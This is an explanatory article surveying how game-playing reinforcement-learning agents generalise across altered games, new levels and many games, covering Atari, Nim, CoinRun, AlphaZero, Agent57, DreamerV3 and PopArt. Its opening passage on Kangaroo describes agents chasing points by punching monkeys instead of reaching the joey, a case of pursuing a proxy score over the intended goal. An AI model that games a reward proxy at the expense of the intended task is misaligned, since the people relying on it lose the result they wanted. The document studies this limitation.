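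Kangaroo is a less clear case. The player is a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes those points. Blüml and colleagues say that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, and they call this misalignment with the goal of the game. But the agents were trained to maximise the score, and punching monkeys raised it, so the fault lies at least partly in using the score to stand for the goal.

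Giving an agent objects and their positions instead of raw pixels can remove some shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues tested an agent whose input hid the background and kept only the objects. In an altered version of Pong, its score fell from 18 to 12, while ordinary PPO's fell from 18 to −15. In Boxing, changing the player's colour cut its score from 94 to 80 and PPO's from 99 to −1. But all the object-based agents still scored 0 in a version of Kangaroo without the dangers. Representing objects seems to help most when the change is visual, and someone usually has to adapt the object detection to each new domain.

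### A simple game that resists pattern learning

An agent can also fail in its own unaltered game if it meets positions it has not mastered. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Nim. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is impartial, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position, whereas in chess each player may move only pieces of one colour.

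Nim has had a complete solution since 1901. A player applies it by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sizes are 011, 100 and 101, and the counts are two, one and two. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making every count even. Here the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

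The solution to Nim depends on parity, or whether a count is even or odd. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn because part of the position gives almost no clue to the answer. If one heap is covered, the hidden counters could make the position a win or a loss, whatever the other heaps look like. In Go, a player who is well ahead on the visible part of a partly covered board is probably ahead overall, so a network can start with rough clues like that and refine them.

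Learning from self-play makes this worse. An AlphaZero-style agent combines a search through possible moves with a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It plays against itself and trains the network on the results. Early in training it plays badly, so it often loses from winning positions and labels them as losing. A modest share of wrong labels can keep a network from learning parity any better than chance. The network then guides the search poorly, and the agent's games don't improve enough to correct the labels.

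Zhou and Riis used starting heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. With five heaps there are 3,840 positions, and after 500 rounds of training the network correctly identified the winner in about 90% of them. With six heaps and 46,080 positions, its accuracy was a little over 60%. With seven heaps and 645,120 positions, its accuracy stayed near 50%, and its preferred move was right hardly more often than a random one. Yet the seven-heap agent's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds before levelling off, which shows that an agent can get better at beating weak opponents without learning the principle of the game.

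Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which can win from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. Suppose the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. An agent can win by taking both counters from the larger heap. The players must then remove the single counters one at a time, and the agent will get the last one whatever it does. The agent can therefore be a champion by memorising one move. But to find the best move when the heap of two is still there and some single counters are gone, it must know whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

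Search can hide the same weakness in chess. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a position built to imitate a variant of Nim. Leela's network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning move, though a very short search corrected the choice. In Go, KataGo and similar programs play at a superhuman level but have lost to opponents that steer them into unusual positions.

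The Nim experiments used a small network, and the agent searched only 50 to 100 times before each move, so a larger system might handle seven heaps. Zhou and Riis found that adding layers to their network made training less stable, and they expect agents of this kind to fail on large enough boards in any case. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) announces research in the journal *Machine Learning* that similarly concludes that learning patterns is not enough and that abstract representations or hybrid methods may help. A short program that calculates the parities plays Nim perfectly.

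Agents fail at Nim and Pong for different reasons. In Pong, a simple but wrong pattern works throughout training. In Nim, almost no pattern simpler than the full rule works, so the agent can rely on little except positions it remembers.

### Earlier tests with altered games and new levels

Researchers had noticed this kind of brittleness well before 2025. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues moved the paddle in Breakout up by a few pixels. A deep reinforcement learning agent called A3C then averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 if its input also labelled the objects. Their own system averaged 41.4, compared with 36.3 in ordinary Breakout. It also did better than A3C when a wall blocked the middle of the screen or the target moved to a new place after each hit.

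Their system learns a world model made of small cause-and-effect rules, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick. It chooses actions by working backward from a reward. Moving the paddle doesn't change those rules, so the system can make a new plan without more training. However, it started from a list of objects and their attributes, which another program would have to extract from the screen in a normal video game.

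The result is weak evidence about A3C. That agent trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual amount for Atari, and the paper gives no score for it in ordinary Breakout. It may have played badly even with the paddle in its usual position. The later Atari experiments are more convincing because they used thoroughly trained agents and measured their scores before and after the change.

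In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents could play new levels of the same game. They used simple arcade games from the General Video Game AI framework, including a version of Zelda in which the player must find a key and leave through a door without dying. An agent trained on one human-designed Zelda level averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four human-designed levels, its averages were between −0.58 and 0.07, no better overall than random play. An agent trained on four of the levels did well on all of them but averaged only 1.91 on the fifth.

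They also trained agents on levels from a program that generated a new level for every attempt and made the levels harder as the agent improved. With enough training, this raised the average score to 4.51 out of 6.87 on new, difficult Zelda levels from the same generator. Averages on the human-designed levels were lower, between 0.88 and 3.74. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agent won 57% of difficult generated levels and none of the five human-designed ones. One human-designed level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produced, but this doesn't explain the other four failures.

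### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how the number of training levels affects an agent's performance on new levels. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin at the far right. They trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Total practice was the same for every set, so agents with fewer levels repeated each one more often. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by DQN's network design and IMPALA's larger one.

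| Training levels | DQN's design, training levels | DQN's design, new levels | IMPALA's design, training levels | IMPALA's design, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, the agents solved almost all of those levels but only about two-thirds of new ones, whether they used DQN's network design or IMPALA's. With 16,000 training levels, the gap nearly disappeared. IMPALA's design needed far fewer training levels than DQN's to solve 90% of new ones, so the result depends on the network as well as the training data. The researchers also improved results on new levels by hiding random patches of the screen or adding random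 actions during training.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test from CoinRun, a single easy game, to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. They trained a separate agent for each game and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score as well on new levels as on practised ones. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers think this is because the easier levels teach skills that help with the harder ones.

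Agents also trained on levels in a fixed order, starting each attempt from the first level. This resembles ordinary Atari training, where a game begins in much the same way each time. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games. But tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

### Whether varied levels solve the problem

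These results support the view that the agents in the altered-Atari experiments failed because their training never varied, and that better training would fix this. For level layouts, this is largely right. An agent trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels can't do well by memorising one route, and it can usually handle routes it has never seen.

However, varied levels remove a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of them. The coin in CoinRun always lies at the far right, so an agent that learned to avoid obstacles and run right would collect it as reliably as one that looked for the coin. Training on two million levels instead of 100 would not separate these two rules unless the designer moved the coin in some of them. Similarly, a designer could train a Pong agent against opponents that move in different ways, but only if someone suspected that the opponent's paddle was a problem. Blüml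 and colleagues also warn that their set of game changes would be less useful as a test if developers trained agents to handle those particular changes.

A more basic reply is that an altered game is a different task, and nobody trained the agent for it. This is formally correct, because the altered Pong has different rules for what happens next. The reply is also reasonable when the change removes a main source of points, as in Kangaroo, or adds pursuers, as in Bank Heist. People may find the altered versions familiar only because they have prior knowledge that the agent lacks.

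The defence is less persuasive when DQN loses most of its score in Space Invaders because the shields are moved three pixels. Any two situations differ in some way, so a skill that works only when nothing has changed is of little use. Still, as with AlphaGo and checkers, the failure is in the trained network rather than the algorithm, which could probably learn the altered game if it trained on it.

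Even complete success on new CoinRun levels would not make an agent a general game player. All the levels have the same controls, kinds of obstacle and goal, so the agent can learn these once. In an unfamiliar game it would have to work out what the controls do, which objects are dangerous and what earns points. Procgen contains 16 games with the same controls and screen format, but each agent trained on only one of them, so only the algorithm was reused across games, as with DQN on Atari.

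## One algorithm for many games, and what is still set by hand

Algorithm reuse is the weakest of the three senses in which a system can play many games, because every game still gets its own network. Its main value is that it saves people work. In 2017 Justesen and colleagues considered it a significant challenge to develop an algorithm that could learn games as different as Atari games, Doom and StarCraft. Researchers still had to work hard to design the network and the reward function for each type of game. Several systems have since automated parts of that work.

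### Chess, shogi and Go with one method

Each of the systems from before 2025 removed a different part of the designer's job. A traditional chess program such as Stockfish judges positions with a formula that people wrote, which has terms for features like king safety and pawn structure. It also has a book of openings and tables of solved endings. AlphaZero has none of these and learns to judge positions and suggest moves by playing against itself.

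Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaZero to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go.

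AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating a Go position doesn't change who is winning. AlphaZero's designers gave this up because it fails in chess, where pawns only move forward. They changed only one setting between games, the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

However, people still designed the network's input and output for each game. The chess network receives 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Twelve grids show where each side's six kinds of piece stand, and two show whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these 14 grids for each of the last eight positions, which makes 112. The other seven give the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The Go network receives 17 grids and the shogi network 362. The chess network's output covers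 4,672 conceivable moves, or 73 from each square, and the program uses the rules of chess to remove the illegal ones.

Someone who knows the rules has to write all this out, but the exact layout may not matter much. When Silver and colleagues replaced the output grids with a plain list of moves in chess and shogi, the program learned a little more slowly but ended up about as strong.

AlphaZero also uses the rules to work out where each move would lead. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model to do this, so nobody has to program the consequences of each move into its search. This made the approach usable for Atari games too. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that MuZero beat the human reference score in 51 of 57 Atari games, with a human-normalised score of 27,469% in Beam Rider. But it averaged only 0.4 points in Venture, where the human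 reference score was 1,187.5, and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge.

### How Agent57 adapts to each game

The hardest Atari games are hard for different reasons. Montezuma's Revenge requires a lot of exploration because the first reward is hard to reach. In Skiing, the whole reward comes at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so an agent must give weight to rewards far in the future. A designer could set the amount of exploration and the discount on later rewards by hand for each game. Agent57 adjusts both during training, and in 2020 it became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference score in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark.

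To encourage exploration, Agent57 adds a bonus to the reward from the game:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high when the agent observes something unlike what it has already seen in the same attempt, and it can be up to five times higher if the observation has also been rare throughout training. The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own β, from 0 to 0.3, and its own discount, from 0.9999 to 0.99. Policies with a low β mostly exploit what the agent has learned and have higher discounts. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value with a discount of 0.9999, but only about 0.004% with a discount of 0.99. The exploratory policies can use lower discounts because novelty rewards are much more frequent than points.

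All 32 policies use the same weights, and the policy's number is one of the inputs. Agent57 estimates future game reward and future novelty with two separate networks and combines the estimates. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a small room where an attempt ended as soon as the agent picked up a coin. Going straight to the coin was best for game reward, but the agent earned the most novelty by avoiding it and visiting the rest of the room. An agent with a single network struggled to learn the direct route when the novelty bonus was large, and using separate networks made learning it much more reliable.

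A method known as a bandit chooses among the 32 policies. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the problem of finding the one that pays best. At the start of each attempt, the bandit either picks a policy at random or picks the one with the highest value of

average recent score + √(1 / number of recent attempts)

If one policy has averaged 10 points over 25 recent attempts and another has averaged 9.8 over four, the bandit adds a bonus of 0.2 to the first and 0.5 to the second, because it has tried the second less. The totals are 10.2 and 10.3, so it picks the second. The averages count only points from the game, so the bandit favours exploratory policies only as long as they lead to points. It leaves out older attempts because the policies keep changing. In Skiing, the bandit soon settled on a high discount factor, which gives more weight to later rewards. In Gravitar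 and Crazy Climber, it first favoured exploratory policies with low discount factors and later moved toward policies with higher ones.

Agent57 beat the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. Even then, it scored −4,203 against the human's −4,337, a human-normalised score of only 101%. That figure comes from the best average the agent reached at any point in training, so the claim that it beat people at all 57 games is only just true. Agent57's median over all the games was 1,933%, lower than MuZero's 2,381%, but it did better in the games where MuZero failed.

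Later work greatly reduced the amount of play an agent needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that an agent called MEME averaged about 862,000 points in Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had fewer than 3,000 after a billion.

### Games with hidden information

AlphaZero's search assumes that both players can see the whole position. In poker, the best action depends on cards a player can't see, and a predictable player gives information away. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, anyone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices.

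*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combined self-play with a search that can handle hidden information. The search tracks the probabilities of what each player might be holding and shifts toward actions that would have done better. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so the "regrets" for not playing them are 1 and 2. The player next chooses in proportion to these regrets, playing paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time. If both players keep adding up their regrets and choosing this way, their average play approaches an equal mix of all three moves, which no opponent can exploit.

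Student of Games beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by an average of 0.7 chips per hand, where the larger compulsory bet was 100 chips. It also beat the best existing program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose location is usually hidden. It was strong at chess and Go but clearly weaker than AlphaZero, winning two of 400 games in one Go match. Schmid and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden, so a method that covers more kinds of game may be worse at some of them.

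They also made some choices separately for each game. In poker, where a player can bet almost any number of chips, they cut about 20,000 possible actions to four or five. They trained with 10 simulations per search in poker and 400 in chess and Go. Their guarantee of approaching perfect play applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it does not cover most video games.

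### How DreamerV3 keeps one set of settings

An algorithm may work in many games, but only after someone has found good settings for each. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, recommends trying several values of three settings on every new task. The recommended values give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, and testing each one requires training an agent. DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, was meant to make this search unnecessary.

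*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with three parts. A world model predicts what will happen after each action, a critic estimates the return, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from short sequences that the world model generates, instead of directly from the game. Three difficulties had previously forced people to change the settings.

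One was the size of the numbers, since a reward may be 1 in one game and 10,000 in another. DreamerV3 learns to predict a compressed version of large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign of x × ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. Values near zero stay almost the same, and the network can learn very large values without huge corrections to its weights.

Another difficulty was how much to explore. The actor gets a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, and a bonus that is right for one game may be negligible in another where returns are in the thousands. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by their typical range, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile, but never by less than 1. Without this minimum, if the agent had found almost no reward and its returns varied by only 0.01, dividing by 0.01 would make meaningless differences 100 times larger and could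 stop it exploring too soon.

The remaining difficulty was how much visual detail to keep. The world model compresses each image into a code, which must contain enough information to reconstruct the image but also be predictable from what came before. Complex 3D scenes favour a simpler code because much of their detail is irrelevant. In a game with a plain background, a few pixels may be the ball, so the code needs to keep small details. Earlier world models needed a different balance between reconstruction and predictability for each case. Once the prediction error is below a fixed threshold, DreamerV3 stops training the code to be more predictable and concentrates on reconstructing the image.

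Hafner and colleagues removed such techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Each technique contributed to the average result but was critical in only some tasks, as we would expect if different games cause different problems.

*Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, published in *Nature* in April 2025, describes DreamerV3, an algorithm that learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration. The tasks included playing Atari games, navigating 3D mazes and controlling simulated robots. Overall, DreamerV3 did better than many algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular benchmarks. The computer scientist Keyon Vafa, quoted by Scientific American (2025), called the results "fantastic" and the problem "notoriously hard".

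DreamerV3's single configuration did not work equally well in every game. In Skiing, it scored −29,965, far below the random score of −17,098, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored 1,852, compared with the human score of 4,753. Its discount is fixed at 0.997, which may partly explain the low Skiing score, given how Agent57 learned that game.

The researchers also adjusted some things outside the shared list of settings. They used a network with 12 million weights for robot control and one with 200 million elsewhere, and they report that the smaller network controlled robots just as well as the larger one. The amount of training per step of play varied by a factor of 32 between benchmarks. They chose these values to suit the available computing power and the amount of play each benchmark allows. Making these choices by hand is much less work than searching for good settings in every game.

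Results from fixed settings are more convincing when the designers could not have tuned those settings for the test. Researchers can keep adjusting an algorithm on familiar benchmarks until one configuration suits them all. Minecraft is better evidence because training takes about nine days on one graphics processor, so extensive tuning would have been difficult. Finding a diamond there requires a long series of steps to gather materials and make tools. With the algorithm's default settings, all ten agents found at least one diamond during training. No earlier algorithm had found a diamond without human data or a specially designed series of lessons. The trained agents still found a diamond in only 0.4% of attempts.

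### What people still supply

The table compares what the designers provided in three cases.

| | AlphaZero in chess | Agent57 in Atari games | DreamerV3 in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 119 grids showing pieces and special rules | Grey screen image | Small colour image, counts of more than 400 items, health, hunger and breath |
| Actions | 4,672 encoded moves, with illegal ones removed | 18 joystick actions, each repeated for four frames | A fixed list that includes ready-made crafting commands |
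| Reward | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Points scored in the game | +1 for each of 12 milestones, and 0.01 gained or lost per heart of health |
| Length limit | A maximum number of moves, then a draw | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Source of practice | 44 million games against itself | 256 copies of the game at once | 64 copies of the game at once |

Some of these choices make a game considerably easier to learn. Minecraft has no score, so the DreamerV3 agents received a point the first time they obtained each item on a list that leads from a log to a diamond. The list came from an earlier research competition. The agents also received a record of the most they had held of each item, which showed the milestones they had already reached. Breaking a block normally requires holding a key down for a long time, which is hard for an agent that picks its actions partly at random, so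 the researchers made blocks easier to break. They also kept the jump key pressed for a fifth of a second, because a single step was too short to trigger a jump.

Not everything in the table should count as a weakness of the agent, since a person who tries a new game also gets a screen, a controller and usually some idea of how to win. But a person can normally use the standard controller and doesn't need a point for picking up a log. The more a designer changes the controls or divides the goal into steps, the less we can learn from the result about what the algorithm can do by itself.

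This method depends on the simulator, which is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the agent. Agent57's practice in the Atari game Skiing would have taken 41 years on a single copy running at normal speed. Even with all its settings right, the method would be impractical for a game that can't run faster than normal or in many copies.

### Moving an Atari agent to StarCraft

StarCraft is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies at the same time. Suppose a designer has an agent that plays Atari games from greyscale images of the screen, using 18 joystick actions, and wants to train it on StarCraft. The designer could keep the learning rule but would have to change most of the rest of the system.

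An Atari screen usually shows most of what matters, but a StarCraft player sees only part of a large map, and enemy units are often hidden. The designer would first need to add an overview of the map or a list of visible units to the agent's input, and give the agent some form of memory for what it saw earlier.

The actions are harder to represent. Say the player has 10 units and can give any group of them one of eight orders, aimed at any point on a 64-by-64 grid. There are 1,023 possible groups, which makes 1,023 × 8 × 4,096, or about 33.5 million, possible commands. An Atari network has one output for each action, which is impractical with this many. If the network instead chooses the units, the order and the target separately, it needs only 10 + 8 + 4,096 = 4,114 outputs, but the designer has to build the structure of StarCraft commands into it.

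DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, builds each action through a series of choices. It chooses the type of action first and then details such as the units and the target, with later choices depending on earlier ones. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in the same year, also splits each action into parts.

People often have to design the reward by hand too. StarCraft has no running score, so the natural reward is a win or a loss after thousands of actions. Justesen and colleagues describe earlier agents that learned small battles with a reward equal to the damage they inflicted minus the damage they suffered. This reward gives immediate feedback, but in a full game an agent trained on it might look for easy fights and neglect its base. OpenAI Five received extra reward for actions such as collecting gold and killing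 enemy heroes. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, and its training also rewarded it for following the order in which people construct buildings and units.

Finally, the designer must supply opponents, a time limit and enough computing power. Justesen and colleagues discuss an early StarCraft II agent that trained on 3,840 processors and learned only one pairing of the game's factions on one map. It beat the game's strongest built-in opponent but lost every game against players in the Diamond league. Justesen and colleagues thought that learning the whole game directly from the state might be infeasible "for the foreseeable future". AlphaStar soon showed that this was too pessimistic, but its special action structure and use of games played by humans support their broader claim about design effort.

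### The claim about design effort in 2025 and 2026

DreamerV3 is the strongest evidence against the claim that each type of game needs its own network. Agents with the same basic design learned to play 2D arcade games, 3D environments and Minecraft, and only the parts that process input and produce actions had to be adapted to each game. However, its benchmarks did not include a real-time strategy game, so it has not passed the StarCraft part of the test Justesen and colleagues set.

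Research on drones also suggests that some tuning remains. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) tested DreamerV3-style world models in several simulated flying environments and found that one configuration worked across them without further adjustment. But the researchers first compared network sizes and other settings, and kept the ones that gave the lowest error. Their result is evidence that settings can carry over between similar environments, but weaker evidence that the default settings are good enough for a new kind of task.

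*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. It practised inside its world model, so it did not need a fast copy of the game. Progress in this one complex game still involved a good deal of design, including a new training objective and network architecture to make the world model accurate enough.

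The claim about rewards has held up better than the claim about networks. Nobody needs to design a reward for a game that has a score, and this was already true of Atari in 2013. Minecraft has no score, and DreamerV3 still depended on a list of milestones that people had written, because better handling of large and small rewards doesn't help an agent decide what to aim for.

An algorithm that learns many games with the same settings is more useful because people can try it on a new problem without weeks of tuning. But the networks it trains are no more general. Training DreamerV3 on a hundred more games would produce a hundred more networks, and the last would start with no more knowledge than the first. MIT Technology Review pointed out the same limit in Agent57, which could learn 57 games but had to retrain for each one.

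## One network trained on many games at once

The same DQN settings worked across 49 Atari games, but Plaat notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. A single network trained on all the games together could reuse what they have in common, such as the need to track moving objects. In early attempts, however, it usually played worse than separate networks trained on one game each.

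Many copies of the games run in parallel, the same network chooses the actions in all of them, and each update uses experience from several games. The Atari joystick has at most 18 actions, so one set of outputs can serve every game. Training is difficult because every game changes the same weights.

### How an update for one game can harm another

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. With several games, the total loss is normally the sum of the games' losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients.

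Suppose a network has only two weights. Game A's gradient is (100, −20) and game B's is (−1, 2). Raising the first weight and lowering the second would reduce B's loss but increase A's. The sum of the gradients is (99, −18), almost the same as A's gradient alone, so the update moves both weights in the wrong direction for B.

We can find the effect on each game by multiplying its gradient by the sum, weight by weight, and adding the results:

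- Game A: 100 × 99 + (−20) × (−18) = 10,260
- Game B: (−1) × 99 + 2 × (−18) = −135

The loss falls if the result is positive and rises if it is negative. With a step size of 0.001, A's loss falls by about 10.3 and B's rises by about 0.135. Training on A has made the network worse at B, which is called interference.

B is at a disadvantage partly because its gradient is much shorter, with a length of about 2.2 against A's 102. Dividing each gradient by its own length gives (0.98, −0.20) for A and (−0.45, 0.89) for B, which add up to (0.53, 0.70). The dot product of this sum with each original gradient is about 39.4 for A and 0.86 for B. Both are positive, so a small step against the sum lowers both losses.

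The two gradients still point in conflicting directions. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is negative. Here it is −140/228, or about −0.61. Scaling the gradients to equal length protects B when there is only one other game, but if a third game had a gradient in the same direction as A's, B's loss would rise again even after scaling. A method for training on many games may therefore have to deal with both the size and the direction of the gradients.

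### Unequal rewards, unequal difficulty and limited capacity

Gradients differ in size mainly because games score on different scales. DQN trains its network to reduce a squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the error. An estimate off by 1,000 points therefore produces a gradient 1,000 times as large as one off by one point.

Limiting each reward to +1, −1 or 0, as DQN does, removes only part of the imbalance. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) that the return also depends on how often rewards arrive. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of 100, while a reward of 1 on every hundredth step gives an average return of 1. Returns also grow as the agent improves, so nobody can work out the right scale for each game before training.

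Easy games may cause a different problem. Pu and colleagues trained one network on eight Atari games with UniZero, a method that learns a world model and uses it to plan. The network quickly mastered Pong. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. At about the same time, many of the network's units became nearly inactive, and the numbers it used to represent the game state grew uncontrollably. They think that gradients from the simpler games overwhelmed those from the harder ones until the network lost much of its ability to learn. The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it.

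A network of fixed size must also store more when it learns more games. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models on about two hours of recorded play from each of 26 Atari games. A model trained on all 26 games predicted what would happen next less accurately than a model of the same size trained on one game. The comparison rather favors the single-game models, because together they have 26 times as many weights as the shared model.

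Larger shared models did better in Kim's experiments. Separate models for six of the games, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, got worse when they became too large, because they overfit their small datasets. Once a model trained on all 26 games was large enough to fit its data, making it larger helped or did no harm in every game. The largest had about 1.2 billion weights, but size alone did not close the gap with the separate models. Kim measured how well the shared models predicted games, not how well an agent could play by using them.

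### What reward clipping destroys

Reward clipping, DQN's limit on rewards, changes the agent's goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping, each gives a reward of 1. An agent that can eat five pellets or catch one ghost in the same time will prefer the pellets, even though the ghost is worth at least four times as many points.

Hessel and colleagues explain that if a game has no negative rewards, an agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much. This works well enough when both goals favour the same behaviour, but when they don't, more training only makes the agent better at scoring often.

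### How PopArt rescales each game

PopArt instead keeps the original rewards and rescales the returns. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced it for single games in 2016, and Hessel and colleagues later adapted it to many games and combined it with IMPALA. An IMPALA network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return. If an action brings a higher return than the network estimated, training makes that action more likely, and a larger difference causes a larger change. A game with large returns can therefore distort both the estimates and the action probabilities.

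PopArt works in four steps:

1. For each game, keep a running average of the returns, μ, and of how widely they vary, σ (the standard deviation).
2. Train the network to predict the normalised return, (return − μ) / σ, instead of the return itself.
3. Use normalised returns to update the policy as well.
4. Whenever μ and σ change, adjust the network's final layer so that its estimates in points stay the same.

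Suppose returns average 2,000 in one game, with a standard deviation of 500, and 10 in another, with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting each game's average and dividing by its standard deviation turns a return of 2,500 in the first game and a return of 12 in the second into 1, so they have similar effects on training.

The last step is needed because the network's output has no fixed meaning in points. If n is the normalised output, the estimated return is σ × n + μ. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 20 and the network outputs 0.5, which means 110 points. If μ then rises to 120 and σ to 40, the same output would mean 140 points, although the network has learned nothing new about that screen. To prevent this, PopArt changes the weights w and the constant b of the final layer:

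new w = (old σ / new σ) × w

new b = (old σ × b + old μ − new μ) / new σ

The output becomes (20 × 0.5 + 100 − 120) / 40 = −0.25, and 40 × (−0.25) + 120 is again 110.

Each game has its own μ, σ and return estimate, but all the games share one policy. The estimates are needed only during training. When the agent plays, the network receives no label for the game, so it has to identify the game from the screen.

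### IMPALA and PopArt on 57 Atari games

Hessel and colleagues trained one network on 57 Atari games with ordinary IMPALA and another on the same games with IMPALA plus PopArt. The table gives each network's median human-normalised score across all the games.

| Training method | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

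With neither clipping nor PopArt, the network learned almost nothing in at least half the games. Clipping made little difference when PopArt was used. PopArt also gives the network a separate return estimate for each game, which might have helped by itself. The researchers tested this by giving ordinary IMPALA separate estimates without the rescaling, and its performance dropped slightly.

PopArt's network was the first whose median score over the 57 games was above the human level, so it outscored the human reference in at least 29 of them. It used 11.4 billion frames, as many as 57 DQN agents would use at 200 million each, and it performed better than those agents. That figure covers only one network. The researchers trained 24 copies in parallel to tune the settings, so the whole experiment used many more frames.

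PopArt removed much of the penalty for sharing a network, but the shared network was still well behind the best single-game agents. In the 2018 IMPALA paper, separate networks for the 57 games had a median score of 191.8%, more than three times the median of IMPALA's shared network. Agent57 and MuZero later reached medians of 1,933% and 2,381% with separate networks, though they used far more play per game.

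Some of the earlier shortfall came from the limited set of actions available to the agent. When Hessel and colleagues tested IMPALA on 30 tasks in 3D environments, they found that it could not solve some of them with the actions it had been given. A larger set improved its results before they added PopArt. A low score on many tasks is therefore not always evidence of interference.

### Reducing conflict between gradients

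PopArt makes the sizes of the updates more equal but does not change their directions. When two gradients conflict, a method called gradient surgery, or PCGrad, removes from each the part that points against the other.

In the example with two weights, this changes A's gradient from (100, −20) to (72, 36). Multiplying the new gradient by B's gives −72 + 72 = 0, so A's update no longer affects B's loss. B's gradient becomes about (0.35, 1.73), so its update no longer affects A's loss. Updating with the sum of the two new gradients reduces both losses.

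Corrections of this kind can take a lot of computation, because 57 games produce 1,596 pairs of gradients to compare. Pu and colleagues tried changing how much weight each game's gradient gets, which takes less computation. Their method still made each training step take about 40% longer, and it helped in only some of the games.

A mixture of experts worked better. In this design, several smaller networks called experts replace part of the network. A component called a router chooses a few experts for each input, and the resulting update leaves the other experts unchanged. If the router sent each of two games to one of eight experts at random, the games would share an expert one time in eight. In practice the router learns which experts to use, but with 26 games and only eight experts, some games must share. All the games also share the parts of the network outside the experts.

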